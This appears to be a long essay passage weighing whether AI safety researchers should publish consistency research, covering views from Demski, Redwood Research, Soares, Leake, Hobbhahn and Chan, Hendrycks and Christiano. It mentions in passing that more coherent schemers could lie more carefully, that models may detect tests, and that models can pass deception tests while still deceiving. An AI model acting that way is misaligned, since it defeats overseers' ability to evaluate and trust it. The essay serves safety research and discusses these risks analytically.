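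Demski's main answer was that the leading developers are racing ahead anyway, and he would rather they do it with less sloppy AI. But he conceded to a different critic that sharing almost any insight useful for capabilities would be a bad idea if those developers are so confident that they wouldn't care about their own AI's advice on whether it was safe to proceed. So q depends on the people who receive the advice as well as on the model that gives it.

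### Is less slop just more capability?

That critic had argued that slop and capability aren't separate things. An AI that produces slop is simply an AI that doesn't work very well, so asking for less slop is asking for more powerful AI. The critic also objected to Wentworth's story on the grounds that if an AI's safety ideas merely sound good, its ideas for improving itself should merely sound good too, and it should never manage to build a superintelligence.

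Demski replied that short-term improvements are much easier to check than long-term effects. A company can quickly test whether a proposed improvement works in the short term and train the AI on the test results. It throws away the failures, so slop among them does little harm. An AI could therefore become good at raising next month's test scores while remaining bad at foreseeing what will go wrong in two years. Demski had watched a software developer try out a tool that was supposed to build whole applications from a prompt. It seemed like magic on a few simple examples, but within hours the developer had lost nearly all enthusiasm for it. Demski expected people to be impressed with future tools for months or years before becoming disappointed.

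This explains how an AI could speed up its own development while producing bad safety research. It doesn't show that a remedy would help safety more than it helps capabilities. A commenter defending Demski's argument supposed that a method might bring forward the abilities useful for safety by three days and dangerous abilities by one. The reply was that the ratio is one to one, because the main thing today's AI lacks, compared with a dangerous superintelligence, is the ability to form a coherent and correct understanding of any complicated subject, and that is what Demski wants to improve. If that is right, safety researchers who want better AI assistants could get the same result by waiting six months.

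Demski answered by picturing every task laid out on a plain, with easy tasks in the middle, harder ones further out, and the height of the ground showing how well AI performs. Models that extrapolate badly form a plateau with sheer edges, because they do almost everything well up to some point and fail just beyond it. Models that extrapolate well form a hill, because their performance declines gradually. He granted that the hill would probably spread to harder tasks faster than the plateau. But people who have only tested a model on the plateau will assume that it also does well on harder tasks, and may rely on it where it fails. The AI may make the same mistake if it can't detect its own blind spots.

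There is reason to think that risk could fall even if safety and capabilities sped up equally. But some consistency methods may make matters worse. When a model's answers vary, users can at least see that the model may be near the point where it fails. Training that made the answers match without making them correct would remove that warning without preventing the failures.

### Waiting for the benefit to arrive

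The one-to-one view leads to a second objection. If superintelligence can be built only after AI gets better at extrapolating, somebody will make that improvement before then. Safety researchers will get its benefits whether or not they speed it up, and can do other useful work in the meantime. Making the improvement earlier helps them only if it lengthens the period between the first AI that can do good safety research and the first superintelligence.

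Suppose the first AI that is good at safety research would arrive in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031, and that publishing a method brings the AI researcher forward to 2029. If nothing else holds superintelligence back, it also arrives a year earlier, in 2030. Safety researchers still get one year of good AI help, and they lose a year of preparation. But if superintelligence also needs computing power that won't exist until 2031, they get two years of help instead of one.

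The critic considered computing power the only plausible second obstacle, and thought the world already had far more of it than superintelligence requires. Many people disagree, but the critic thought they would probably say that more computing power is also the only way to make AI extrapolate better. If they are right, publishing a clever method wouldn't bring the benefit forward.

Demski's defender suggested that the period might also lengthen if an AI became excellent at one subject that safety research needs without becoming dangerous in general. Even a system that only produced novel mathematical ideas for humans to sort through might be useful. The progress in proofs since early 2025 makes this suggestion more plausible. But developers made that progress themselves, which suggests that safety researchers who wanted better mathematical assistants could have waited.

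### Bringing forward the skills that safety work needs

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny make a narrower proposal in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). They consider a developer that is short of time and hands nearly all of its safety work to AI, including building safer successors and deciding strategy. They mostly treat scheming as a separate problem and ask what else the AI would need.

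Their answer is good judgment on questions where people can't easily check the result, such as conceptual research, predicting safety problems and making strategic decisions with little feedback. They guess that matching top human experts would be enough, because the AI could then improve its own judgment and that of its successors. They want AI to be able to take over safety work earlier relative to when it gains more dangerous abilities. They would prefer that the dangerous abilities arrive no sooner, but accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

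The order matters partly because an AI with good judgment could take over while it was still fairly weak in other respects, and they expect weaker AI to be less likely to scheme. That AI would also have more time to work before other dangers arrived. They guess that an AI with a good enough start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. If so, an extra month for safety work would be very valuable, but a method that only brought the other dangers forward by a month could use up the whole lead.

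To build these skills, Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training AI on tasks that demand difficult judgment but have results people can score, such as forecasting and games in which the player is very unsure how the world works. Researchers would then test which tasks also improve judgment on questions that are hard to score. Greenblatt and Stastny distinguish this from making AI more useful in general, which they say would clearly speed up progress and wouldn't be worth the effort in most circumstances. Consistency is a small part of their proposal. They mention penalizing inconsistency in a model's internal state as one possible way to make it more honest.

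Proponents also argue against waiting, because short-term commercial pressure does little to improve AI judgment where feedback is poor and gives developers no reason to control which abilities arrive first. But they think developers might still find helpful methods while trying to make AI better at paid work that is hard to check. Critics reply that poor AI judgment limits AI development as much as it limits safety research, so nobody can improve it for safety alone.

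Redwood Research's proposal and Demski's story also share a political difficulty. An AI with good judgment might tell its developer that the company is being reckless, which would give the company a reason to train the honesty out of it. Or the company's leaders might ignore the advice. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance that AI takes over, than a 20% chance of building it with no such risk.

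### What would have to be true

This case depends on honest mistakes making up a large part of the danger. Demski says that his proposal has a downside in worlds where slop isn't what causes the disaster, and that a method mustn't make scheming much more likely. If early AI has hostile aims, greater coherence may make it more capable and more careful in its lies.

The method also has to improve answers that people can't check, by enough to make up for the lost time. To show this, a researcher would need evidence that the model gives better answers, or more often responds "I don't know" instead of guessing, on questions unlike those it was trained on. Higher scores on mathematics or programming tests wouldn't be enough, because feedback is best in those areas.

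The improvement also has to come early enough to matter. That requires either that developers would have been slow to make it themselves, or that something else holds back the dangerous abilities while safety researchers use it. And the people in charge have to assign the better AI to safety work and be willing to stop if that work shows they should. Otherwise, the improvement mainly helps them build the next model faster.

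If each of these four conditions independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be about 24%. The method might still do some good if one of them failed, so this isn't the chance that publishing helps. But the speed-up doesn't depend on most of them, because a method that developers adopt for commercial reasons speeds up AI whether or not anyone uses the result for safety.

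The view therefore supports some consistency research much better than the rest. Getting a model to admit when it can't tell whether a safety plan would work would directly address the problem in Wentworth's story, and might add little to what the model can do. A better voting scheme for exam questions would raise scores where people can already check the answers. Belief propagation is harder to judge because it would improve both safety research and nearly everything else a model does. Demski's argument for publishing it depends on the benefit to safety research being worth more than the time lost to faster capabilities progress.

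## The case for withholding or avoiding the work

Demski weighs safer models against lost months, as if enough of one could always make up for the other. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, had already rejected such trades in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He disputed the common defense that a project is good on balance if it advances safety more than capabilities. He thought most research defended this way does more harm than good, because some safety work takes a long time however many people work on it.

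### A deadline that extra people can't meet

Soares imagines that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 make up four problems that take 25 years each. Four people could work on these in parallel, but adding more people would not finish any of them sooner, because each step depends on the one before.

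Suppose advanced AI is 26 years away, which gives the field time to finish all 1,000 person-years of research with a year to spare. Then somebody publishes work that completes all 900 person-years of divisible research at once, but also brings AI forward by two years. The field now fails with 996 person-years done, because AI arrives after 24 years, when each of the four long problems needs one more year. This happens even though the published work provides 90% of the research the field needs and takes away less than 8% of the time it has left.

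The example depends on its dates. If AI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 10 years away, the long problems would be out of reach anyway. Nobody knows the real date, so a speed-up lowers the probability of success. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 30 years, losing a day has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of making the difference between success and failure, and losing two months has about a 1 in 180 chance. Small speed-ups could therefore do little harm in Soares's model. More importantly, the model implies that research that doesn't shorten the slowest part of the work may gain nothing, because the field would have finished the rest in time anyway.

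Soares thinks many people can easily share the work of observing how current models behave, but that theories of how minds work come slowly. He compares these theories to general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of concentrated thought. Most consistency research is easy to share, since one team can test paraphrases while another tests flattery. Soares's argument therefore counts against it more than against most safety research. Logical induction and similar theories of coherent belief are closer to the slow kind of work. Soares was more favorable to such theories, even if they might advance capabilities, provided that researchers didn't publish large advances likely to bring AI sooner.

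Commenters replying to Soares questioned how much of the work is slow, since engineering projects speed up a great deal when more people join, as in wartime. The answer was that engineers can divide up a job only after somebody has worked out what to build, and safety research hasn't got that far. Another commenter thought researchers might not need a full theory. If they can make AI of about human ability safe with rough methods, that AI can help them with the next generation, as long as their methods stay ahead of what the models can do.

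Another reply applied the model to capabilities. Building advanced AI may also include slow steps, and research that speeds up only the divisible part wouldn't make it arrive sooner. If developers had to wait three years for new data centers, a better voting method might not change the arrival date. The commenter suspected that Soares thought few such steps remained.

The 25-year figure was always an illustration, and the balance between slow and divisible work is changing. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, writes that AI is rapidly automating the technical execution of safety research. He sees the bottleneck as turning vague worries into precise questions and judging which directions matter, and he thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgment there within 18 months. If he is right, a consistency method that only makes AI better at running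 experiments adds to the automation already under way. A method that improved AI's judgment could shorten the slow work itself, which Soares's model doesn't include. Demski and Redwood Research hope for such a method.

### Three claims that are hard to combine

Opponents of such methods doubt that anyone can improve AI's judgment for safety research alone, because techniques spread beyond their original purpose. For example, training models on logic puzzles has raised their scores on unrelated mathematics tests. The instruction "let's think step by step" helped lead to today's reasoning models, even though it seemed only to draw out what a model could already do.

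In 2026 these opponents pointed out a tension in how supporters defend the work. Supporters may say that they can make quick progress because developers have neglected the problem. But when asked about side effects, they may say that developers have spent billions on capabilities and taken all the easy gains. Most supporters also accept that the skills they want to improve overlap with those that help to build AI. If an outsider can easily improve one of these shared skills, developers have missed at least one easy gain.

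A consistency researcher has to give up one of these claims, and which one depends on the kind of consistency:

- A new voting scheme clearly overlaps with capabilities, because it raises test scores. Either the scheme probably won't beat what developers already have, or they have missed something and the paper will help them.
- Demski's belief propagation faces the same choice with much more at stake. He says openly that it would speed up AI.
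- For cue invariance, a researcher can argue that the overlap is small, since a model that flatters its user less isn't much better at building AI. The overlap isn't zero, because an AI that reports experimental results without bending them to please its supervisor is also a better capabilities researcher.
- Logical consistency between beliefs may be an easy gain that developers have missed because few customers pay for it. The researcher then has to show that it adds little to capabilities, since developers' lack of interest no longer proves that.

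The three claims can all be true. A method could be easy to find and good for safety, but add so little to capabilities that no developer bothered to look for it. The tension is serious only when methods that help safety also add a lot to capabilities.

The same opponents add that some safety projects need time more than they need better AI. Examples are campaigning for a pause in AI development and building ways to verify how companies use their computing power. A faster or more coherent model might not help the campaigners much, because developers would have the best models and could use them to argue against a pause.

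They also distinguish a model's skill at safety research from its trustworthiness. They expect developers to supply most of the skill anyway as models improve, so they would rather safety researchers work on trustworthiness. They recommend, for example, dealing with models' ability to notice when they are being tested. Cue invariance could help by training a model to behave the same whether or not the prompt looks like a test. So even people who oppose speeding up AI's reasoning have reason to support this kind of consistency research.

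williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, raises a danger apart from lost time. Conceptual reasoning here means the kind philosophers do, on problems that nobody can settle by experiment or proof. williawa thinks current models already have somewhat bad aims, and that weakness at this kind of reasoning does much to stop those aims from turning into scheming. Improving it would produce coherent schemers earlier. It would also produce them at a lower level of other abilities, so people would get less useful work out of AI before it became dangerous. Supporters of the research agree that scheming is a bigger concern than lost time, but expect safety to gain more than scheming does.

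This objection applies to Demski's kind of coherence, but much less to training a model to treat two wordings of a refund request alike. Where it applies, keeping the method secret gives only partial protection, because the harm comes from training a capable model with the method, whether or not anyone has published it.

### The appeal to stop publishing

The broadest case for silence covers nearly all AI research. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Tamsin Leake (2024) urged safety researchers to share ideas about AI only in private with trusted colleagues, or not at all. Leake expected capabilities researchers to gain more than safety researchers from almost anything made public, because they are more numerous and better funded. In Leake's view, safety has to succeed before capabilities do, and how quickly it succeeds doesn't otherwise matter.

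Leake anticipated the objection that a single paper hardly matters, and answered that researchers should consider whether its effect is good or bad before considering how large it is. This is sound, and matches the earlier point that a short lead time can't turn a harmful paper into a beneficial one. Leake also argued that an idea can still be dangerous after it is public, because many people may have seen it without using it, and a new paper can draw their attention to it. This is relevant to consistency, where much of the work refines ideas that developers already know. In the comments, Leake made an exception for some theoretical work, mostly on what goals to give an AI, and thought publishing it was generally good.

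One commenter replied that more than ten times as many people were trying to improve capabilities as were trying to improve safety. If the two groups are equally able and have equally good ideas, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10% even if every safety researcher switched to it full time. If safety researchers all stopped publishing instead, and this slowed their work by half, safety research would lose far more than capabilities research would.

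This treats a 1% change in the pace of capabilities as no more important than a 1% change in the pace of safety research. The earlier estimate for the whole field gave capabilities ten times the weight. Call that weight C again, let B again be a safety researcher's contribution to capabilities relative to a full-time capabilities researcher's, and let d be the share of safety progress that silence would cost. With ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, silence does more good than harm if

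C × B / 10 > d.

If C is 10, this reduces to B > d. The field-wide estimate put B at 0.1, and the commenter supposed that d was 0.5, so publishing is clearly better. But if safety researchers added as much to capabilities as full-time capabilities researchers do, B would be 1 and staying silent would be better. The commenter's arithmetic therefore supports Leake less than it appears to. It works only if a lost month matters less than the earlier estimate assumed, or if safety research adds little to capabilities.

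A second problem is that the arithmetic depends on the assumption that ideas from the two groups are equally valuable. Another commenter cited RLHF as a counterexample, though the person who did the arithmetic wasn't persuaded. In any case, an average is a poor guide to a single paper's effect, since most papers have none and a few have a large one.

Untested ideas probably do little harm, though. Commenters with experience of the field pointed out that capabilities researchers see far more ideas than they can try, so they ignore most that lack strong experiments or a respected name. They don't know which ideas will work. A developer gains very little from a paper that only proposes training a model to agree with itself, but one that demonstrates a gain on a large model may save them months of trials. Unfortunately, safety researchers need the same demonstration before they can rely on the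 method.

The figure for d was also only an assumption. If safety researchers could share their work privately and lose only 5% of their progress, withholding would be better even with B at 0.1. If the loss is nearer 50%, withholding makes sense only for work that helps capabilities at least about half as much as deliberate capabilities research does. Because these inputs are so uncertain, the decision depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof. Conjecture wants much stronger evidence than people usually offer before anyone speeds up AI. Leake's critics could ask for equally strong evidence before the field gives up open research.

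### Not doing it, hiding it and sharing it privately

Avoiding a project, doing it in secret, and sharing it only with a trusted group all keep a method out of the public literature, but each has different drawbacks.

A researcher who never develops a method can't leak it. But avoiding the project means losing its safety benefit, less the benefit of whatever the researcher does instead. In *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, 307th (2023) thinks this loss is large for the field as a whole. Anyone who learns how to build a safe general AI will also learn something about how to build a general AI, so avoiding every project with implications for capabilities means avoiding the most promising ones. The loss may be smaller for a single consistency researcher, and one who drops a voting method to work on test cues has probably given up very little.

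307th also argues that individuals who withdraw can slow AI but can't stop it, because only people who worry about the risk will withdraw. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) shares Soares's concern that safety research may need much more time, but considers restraining AI development as a whole. Restraining the leading developers could gain months or years, while withholding one consistency method probably gains days. Someone convinced by Soares might therefore do more good by supporting a general restraint than by withholding a paper, though they could do both.

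MIRI set a precedent for secret research in 2018, when it announced that most of its results would stay inside the organization unless it explicitly decided to release them. A researcher involved, whom 307th quotes, later said MIRI feared that its way of thinking would spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI and speed up OpenAI's work. The researcher concluded that MIRI had been "overly cautious" and hadn't had enough evidence for this fear.

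The main drawback of secrecy is lost criticism. This is a serious problem for consistency methods, because a method can appear to work when it has only made the model repeat the same mistake. The inventor may have tested it on questions where consistent answers happen to be correct, and a critic with different questions could quickly find the fault. Criticism would also show whether the method was worth hiding. Safety researchers who don't follow the latest capabilities work may overestimate how new their ideas are, and if they are too worried to test or discuss them, they may never find out. Secrecy is also hard on people early in their careers, who need published work to show what they can do.

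A training method can't improve deployed models while it stays secret, but a consistency test may be more useful if kept private, because developers can't train a model to pass questions they have never seen. The researcher could run the test on each new model and publish only the scores. This would reveal much less than publishing a method for improving consistency, although a bad score might still prompt a developer to look for one.

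Some researchers keep an idea secret only until somebody else publishes it. A commenter on 307th's essay defends this for ideas that people must discover on the way to general AI. The commenter argues that such an idea, if right, will come out sooner or later, and safety researchers can then discuss it freely without having sped anything up. On this view, if others would build a method anyway, that is a reason to wait. Waiting suits agreement across samples, where the wait should be short, but is a poor fit for logical consistency, where it could last for years.

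Researchers who don't publish their work can still get some criticism by sharing it with a trusted group. Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, proposed this for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He wanted a network of people from different organizations who would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He guessed that closing off interpretability would hinder its growth, and that the field wasn't yet close to results that would improve capabilities much. But he expected such results to come before the field had learned enough to make AI safe, so he thought researchers would eventually have to go private. He also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should first target open capabilities research.

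Commenters suggested confidentiality agreements, lists of approved organizations and a forum off the public internet, and accepted that these measures would slow research. One commenter thought Soares had underestimated the harm from secrecy by treating interpretability as a search for insights. The field also produces software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, report problems and fix small faults. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead five years from now if everyone had good tools for looking inside their models by then. The same reasoning applies to code for consistency tests, which improves as people try it on models and languages its authors never considered. A theory of coherent belief would lose less from staying within a small group.

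The group also has to be large enough to find mistakes but small enough to keep secrets. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of leaking a method in a given year. The chance that at least one member leaks it is then about 18% in a group of ten and about 64% in a group of fifty. Leake conceded that no infrastructure for private sharing existed. One critic doubted that any could ever exist, because a community big enough to compete with the developers would also be big enough to attract spies.

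Sharing consistency research privately is also difficult because the people best placed to test a method on the strongest models work for the developers. A group without them can test the method only on weaker models, but including them gives it to companies that want it for their products. A promise not to advance capabilities is hard to interpret when a less sycophantic model is both safer and easier to sell. Private sharing therefore works better for checking a method on small models before deciding whether to release it than for getting it into the models people use.

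## The case for narrowing the objective and deciding paper by paper

A fourth view holds that consistency research is too varied to approve or ban as a whole. A better voting scheme raises test scores, a cure for flattery may barely affect them, and belief propagation might change how developers build models altogether. On this view, researchers should choose a narrower goal and then decide separately whether to publish each result. A researcher can hold this view and still accept much of what the other three claim.

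Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) made a proposal of this kind for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, they argued that the question has no general answer, and that the decision should depend mainly on how much a result helps alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) compared with how much it helps capabilities. They suggested first showing results with high capability potential to a few trusted people and organizations, and publishing low-risk results widely.

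### What to ask about a single result

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways a safety result could advance capabilities. It might improve models directly. It might give capabilities researchers an idea, as when two capabilities papers cited Anthropic's interpretability work as a core motivation. Or it might give developers a tool that shortens their trial and error. In early 2023, they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable.

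Consistency research looks riskier on all three counts. Majority voting raises scores directly. A paper showing that a model can give the right answer, but does so only for some wordings of the question, encourages developers to look for ways to elicit that answer more reliably. A consistency test is also a useful development tool because it needs no answer key, so a developer can easily run it on every new version of a model.

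Hobbhahn and Chan suggest several things to consider before publishing, and most of them carry over to consistency:

- How fundamental is the result? An insight into how networks work could change how developers design or train them, so it carries more risk than a technique for detecting something. Belief propagation would be near the risky end, and a test that detects flattery near the safe end.
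- How much does it add to what is already public? More evidence for a known finding carries very little risk. A paper reporting that one more model fails a paraphrase test would fall into this group.
- Who needs to read it? Most of the direct benefit of interpretability work comes from a fairly small group of safety researchers, whom a private document or a specialist forum can reach. A conference paper reaches many more people who care mainly about capabilities. This works less well for consistency methods, which make deployed models safer only if developers adopt them.
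- How sure is the author? Nobody can take back a published result, so they advise caution by default and asking somebody more senior in case of doubt. But they tell beginners working without a mentor not to worry much, because a first project is very unlikely to do serious harm.

They also expect a few papers to account for most of the good and most of the harm, so someone who has published five minor results without trouble has learned little about whether a major one would be safe. For consistency methods, this suggests spending little time deciding whether to release another paraphrase test and a lot of time deciding whether to release anything that resembles belief propagation.

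Hobbhahn and Chan saw a problem with their own criterion, which was that the better an interpretability tool is for safety, the more it will probably help capabilities. If the two effects always grew in proportion, comparing them would never distinguish one paper from another. A commenter on their post took a similar view, writing that quantum mechanics doesn't divide neatly into a part for bombs and a part for reactors, and that people may learn which insights favored safety only years after publication. Another commenter thought secrecy made sense only when a researcher had a specific reason to expect harm. A physicist might withhold a result on nuclear fission that could help somebody build a bomb, but would have little reason to withhold physics in general. Among consistency methods, the two effects probably do grow together for belief propagation, but not for a method that stops models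 from flattering users.

Hobbhahn and Chan collected opinions from researchers, including Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability. Nanda thought that choosing which project to work on mattered more than deciding whether to publish. He thought most research that could directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing.

### Hendrycks and Christiano on weighing each case

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the questionnaire that Fluri and colleagues filled in, has a stricter rule for choosing projects. He thinks safety researchers should pick work that adds as little as possible to general capabilities, and should measure whether they have succeeded. He defended this rule against Christiano in 2023, in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. In the interview, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called capabilities and alignment "almost the same thing."

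Hendrycks agreed that the underlying goal is to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities. But he didn't want researchers to decide by estimating that ratio, because they are uncertain how their work will affect either one, they want to believe in their own projects, and competition rewards them for making models more powerful. Speed limits have a similar justification. The goal is a sensible balance between speed and safety, but a driver who is late will judge that balance badly, so a fixed limit works better.

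Christiano thought the rule would make researchers give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. In his view, ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities is better than one unit of safety with none, where a unit is whatever takes a similar amount of labor to discover. He would score a project roughly as

safety progress − X × capabilities progress,

where X is how many units of safety it takes to make up for one unit of capabilities. The larger project then wins whenever X is below 9.

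X may be far below that. In the earlier hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 50 work on safety, so the same amount of work adds about 19 times as much, proportionally, to safety research as to capabilities research. Even with the same tenfold weight on capabilities as before, X is only about 0.5. Christiano's larger project then scores about 9.5, compared with 1 for the project with no side effects.

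But the researcher has to guess both inputs, which worries Hendrycks. Suppose the researcher overestimates the safety gain tenfold and underestimates the capability gain tenfold. The project then delivers one unit of safety and ten of capabilities, and its true score is about −4. The larger project would still be the better choice if both errors were threefold, but not if they were fivefold. So the choice between Hendrycks's rule and Christiano's depends largely on how badly researchers misjudge their own work, which neither Hendrycks nor Christiano had measured.

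They also disagreed about what counts as a capability. Hendrycks listed robustness and honesty among the topics researchers can study without making models more capable. Christiano replied that unreliability and confident falsehoods were major obstacles to selling AI, so any work that fixed them in practice would make AI products more valuable. Hendrycks answered that by capabilities he meant general abilities such as reasoning, planning and efficiency, not commercial value. He thought making AI safer, and so easier to sell, would hasten dangerous AI only slightly compared with direct work on capabilities.

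A cure for sycophancy might pass under either definition. Hendrycks could approve of it because it adds little to general ability, and Christiano because he doesn't mind some commercial benefit. They would more likely disagree about belief propagation. Hendrycks may also underrate the commercial effect, since ChatGPT appears to have sped up AI largely by attracting investment. Christiano answered that people should object when a company creates excitement to benefit itself, not when safety research makes a product more useful. He pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot well before ChatGPT and used it for research without creating such excitement.

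Christiano did agree with Hendrycks that researchers shouldn't build bigger models sooner to study their safety problems, partly because they can do that work later, when such models exist anyway. Avoiding every useful topic, by contrast, has no end date, so some easy improvements in safety would never happen. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) adds that most fields advance by solving one real problem at a time, and that researchers learn more about later failures by building a basic remedy and studying it. For example, until somebody trains a model to stop the flattery that users notice, it is hard to find out whether a subtler kind remains.

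A rule may also matter more than any single decision because many people follow it. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%, although almost no individual accounts for even 0.1% of that progress. The commenter's opponent agreed that norms could have a large effect, but thought the ones Hobbhahn and Chan proposed would do more harm than good.

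### Measuring safety and capability separately

Hendrycks wants to replace the guesses with experiments. In comments posted under the name Dan H, he says common sense is too unreliable for deep learning and admits that he still doesn't understand why some of his own methods work. He counts it as reasonable evidence of differential progress if a method improves the intended safety measure without changing measures of general ability, and as evidence against it if general ability rises too.

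To test a method for reducing sycophancy, a researcher could train two copies of a model for the same length of time, one with the method and one on ordinary data. The researcher would then compare how often each copy agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, and how well each does at mathematics, programming and long tasks. The copy trained on ordinary data is needed because extra training can raise scores whatever the method.

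In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, studied how closely safety tests track general capability. They combined the scores of 22 chat models on 14 general tests into a single capability score, which accounted for 71% of the variation, and compared each safety test with it. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a correlation of 0.83 with capability, so it mostly measured something that developers were already improving. Resistance to sycophancy had a correlation of −0.73, meaning that more capable models tended to flatter users more.

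These models are now old, and the correlations may have changed, but at the time the result was a good argument for working on sycophancy, because general progress was making it worse. Ren and colleagues compared different models and did not train any of them to be less sycophantic, so the result doesn't show that reducing sycophancy would leave capabilities unchanged. A researcher with a new method still needs to run the experiment with two copies.

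Measuring general ability is also hard, because short tests can miss gains in reliability. Suppose an agent has to get 20 steps right in a row to finish a task. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it finishes the task about 67% of the time. If a consistency method raises the rate for each step to 99%, it finishes about 82% of the time. A test of single questions might not detect the one-point gain, but a customer would notice that the agent finished more tasks, and so would a developer using it for AI research.

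Hendrycks has written that bigger models and more training data don't automatically provide extreme reliability, and he considers this a reason for safety researchers to work on reliability. But it also makes the work riskier under his own rule. If unreliability keeps agents from doing long tasks, and ordinary progress is slow to fix it, a method that makes agents more reliable could speed up capabilities considerably.

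Researchers applying his rule also have to update their decisions as the evidence changes. Hendrycks said that if robustness work became the best way to raise general scores, many capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move to something else. This has arguably happened with majority voting. At the other extreme, a method that noticeably lowers a model's scores has no capability externality, but developers are unlikely to use it.

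### When narrowing changes the effects

The most obvious way to narrow consistency research is to target a named fault, such as sycophancy. This changes the research's effects if it changes the training. For example, a researcher might train only on prompts in which the user states an opinion, then confirm that general scores haven't risen. But presenting a voting method as a remedy for invented facts narrows only the method's description if the researcher would have run the same experiment under a broader one.

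Even a narrow experiment can produce a method with broad uses. A developer could take Irpan and colleagues' method, replace the user's opinion with irrelevant documents or odd formatting, and perhaps get an agent that is harder to distract. The researcher therefore has to consider the method's other possible uses as well as its use in the paper.

Another option is to test models for consistency without training them on it. A test doesn't alter the model, and it can still improve safety if people use the results to decide when to trust the model's answers. But developers can easily turn the test into a training target, because it measures the same distance between responses that consistency training reduces.

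If companies train their models to pass a published test for sycophancy, that may be what the test's author hoped for. Training models to pass a test for deception is more dangerous. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that the models can pass while still deceiving people in ways the test doesn't cover. They call this "leaking the alignment test set" and would keep some tests in reserve.

A researcher might write ten kinds of consistency checks, publish seven and keep three private. If a developer trains on the seven and the model improves on all ten, the model has probably learned something more general than how to pass the published checks. Someone discussing coherence training with Jonathan Uesato similarly said that honesty becomes much more plausible once a model generalizes to new coherence checks. If the model improves only on the seven, its better scores are little evidence of whether anyone should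 trust it.

Researchers can also publish measurements and hold back the training recipe. How much this achieves depends on what they measure. If they report that existing models contradict themselves, developers learn about a problem. If they report that a secret method halved the contradictions without reducing accuracy, developers also learn that a solution exists, which could be enough for a large company to start looking for it.

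The value of withholding a recipe also depends on how hard it is to guess. Anyone who reads that a model gives the same answers with and without a cue can guess that somebody trained it on pairs of prompts. Withholding that recipe might delay developers by weeks, and it would prevent other safety researchers from checking whether the method works. Withholding a complicated recipe that took many failed attempts to find could delay developers for much longer. So this kind of narrowing helps most with methods like belief propagation, if anyone finds one, and very little with methods that can be described in a sentence.

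### The five kinds of consistency under the four views

The table below applies the arguments for these four views to each of the five kinds of consistency. The people who developed the views did not rate each kind themselves, so the advice is an inference from what they wrote. The entries for commercial demand and safety gain are judgments, not measurements.

| Kind of consistency | Commercial demand | Likely safety gain | Publish because others would build it | Advance it despite the speed-up | Withhold or avoid it | Narrow it and decide by paper |
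|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across samples | High | Low, and negative if it hides shared errors | Publish, since little is at stake | Give it low priority, since it does little for questions people can't check | Work on something else | Publish warnings about shared errors, but not better voting schemes |
| Agreement across paraphrases | Fairly high | Modest | Publish, especially methods for unusual wordings | Publish if the model learns to use its knowledge more widely | Keep training methods private | Publish tests, and measure general ability before releasing a method |
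| Cue invariance | High for flattery, low for signs of a test | Moderate, perhaps high for signs of a test | Publish methods against flattery; the argument is weaker for signs of a test | Publish, since sycophantic AI would do bad safety research | Work on signs of a test, but don't publish broad recipes | Publish methods for named faults along with general scores, and keep some tests private |
| Logical consistency between beliefs | Low so far | Uncertain, possibly high | Find another reason to publish, since developers may not build it soon | Publish early if it improves judgment on hard questions | Keep practical methods private, but continue slow theoretical work | Publish some tests, and hold back training methods with broad effects |
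| Self-verification | High where a computer can check the answer | Uncertain, and best if the model learns to admit doubt | Publish methods for tasks that a computer can check | Publish if it works on questions people can't check | Avoid it, since it improves reasoning in general | Publish methods for admitting doubt, and hold back those that mainly raise scores |

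## What developers already do with agreement and self-checking

A consistency paper can speed up AI only if it gives developers something they don't already have. Developers and university groups have published enough about agreement across samples and self-verification to show fairly precisely what is already possible. Outsiders know much less about the other three kinds of consistency.

### What a vote adds

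Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model picks the right one with probability p each time it tries. If the model tries three times, the right answer wins the vote when it comes up three times or exactly twice, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

At p = 0.6 this comes to 0.216 + 0.432, so a majority vote among three attempts is right 64.8% of the time. At p = 0.4 the vote is right only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. The gap widens with more attempts. With 101 attempts, the vote is right about 98% of the time at p = 0.6 and about 2% of the time at p = 0.4.

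Voting among a model's answers to a question pushes the result towards the answer the model already prefers. If the model leaned towards the right answer on half of an exam's questions and equally towards a wrong answer on the other half, the gains and losses would cancel and the score wouldn't change. Voting does raise real scores, partly because most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win with under half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

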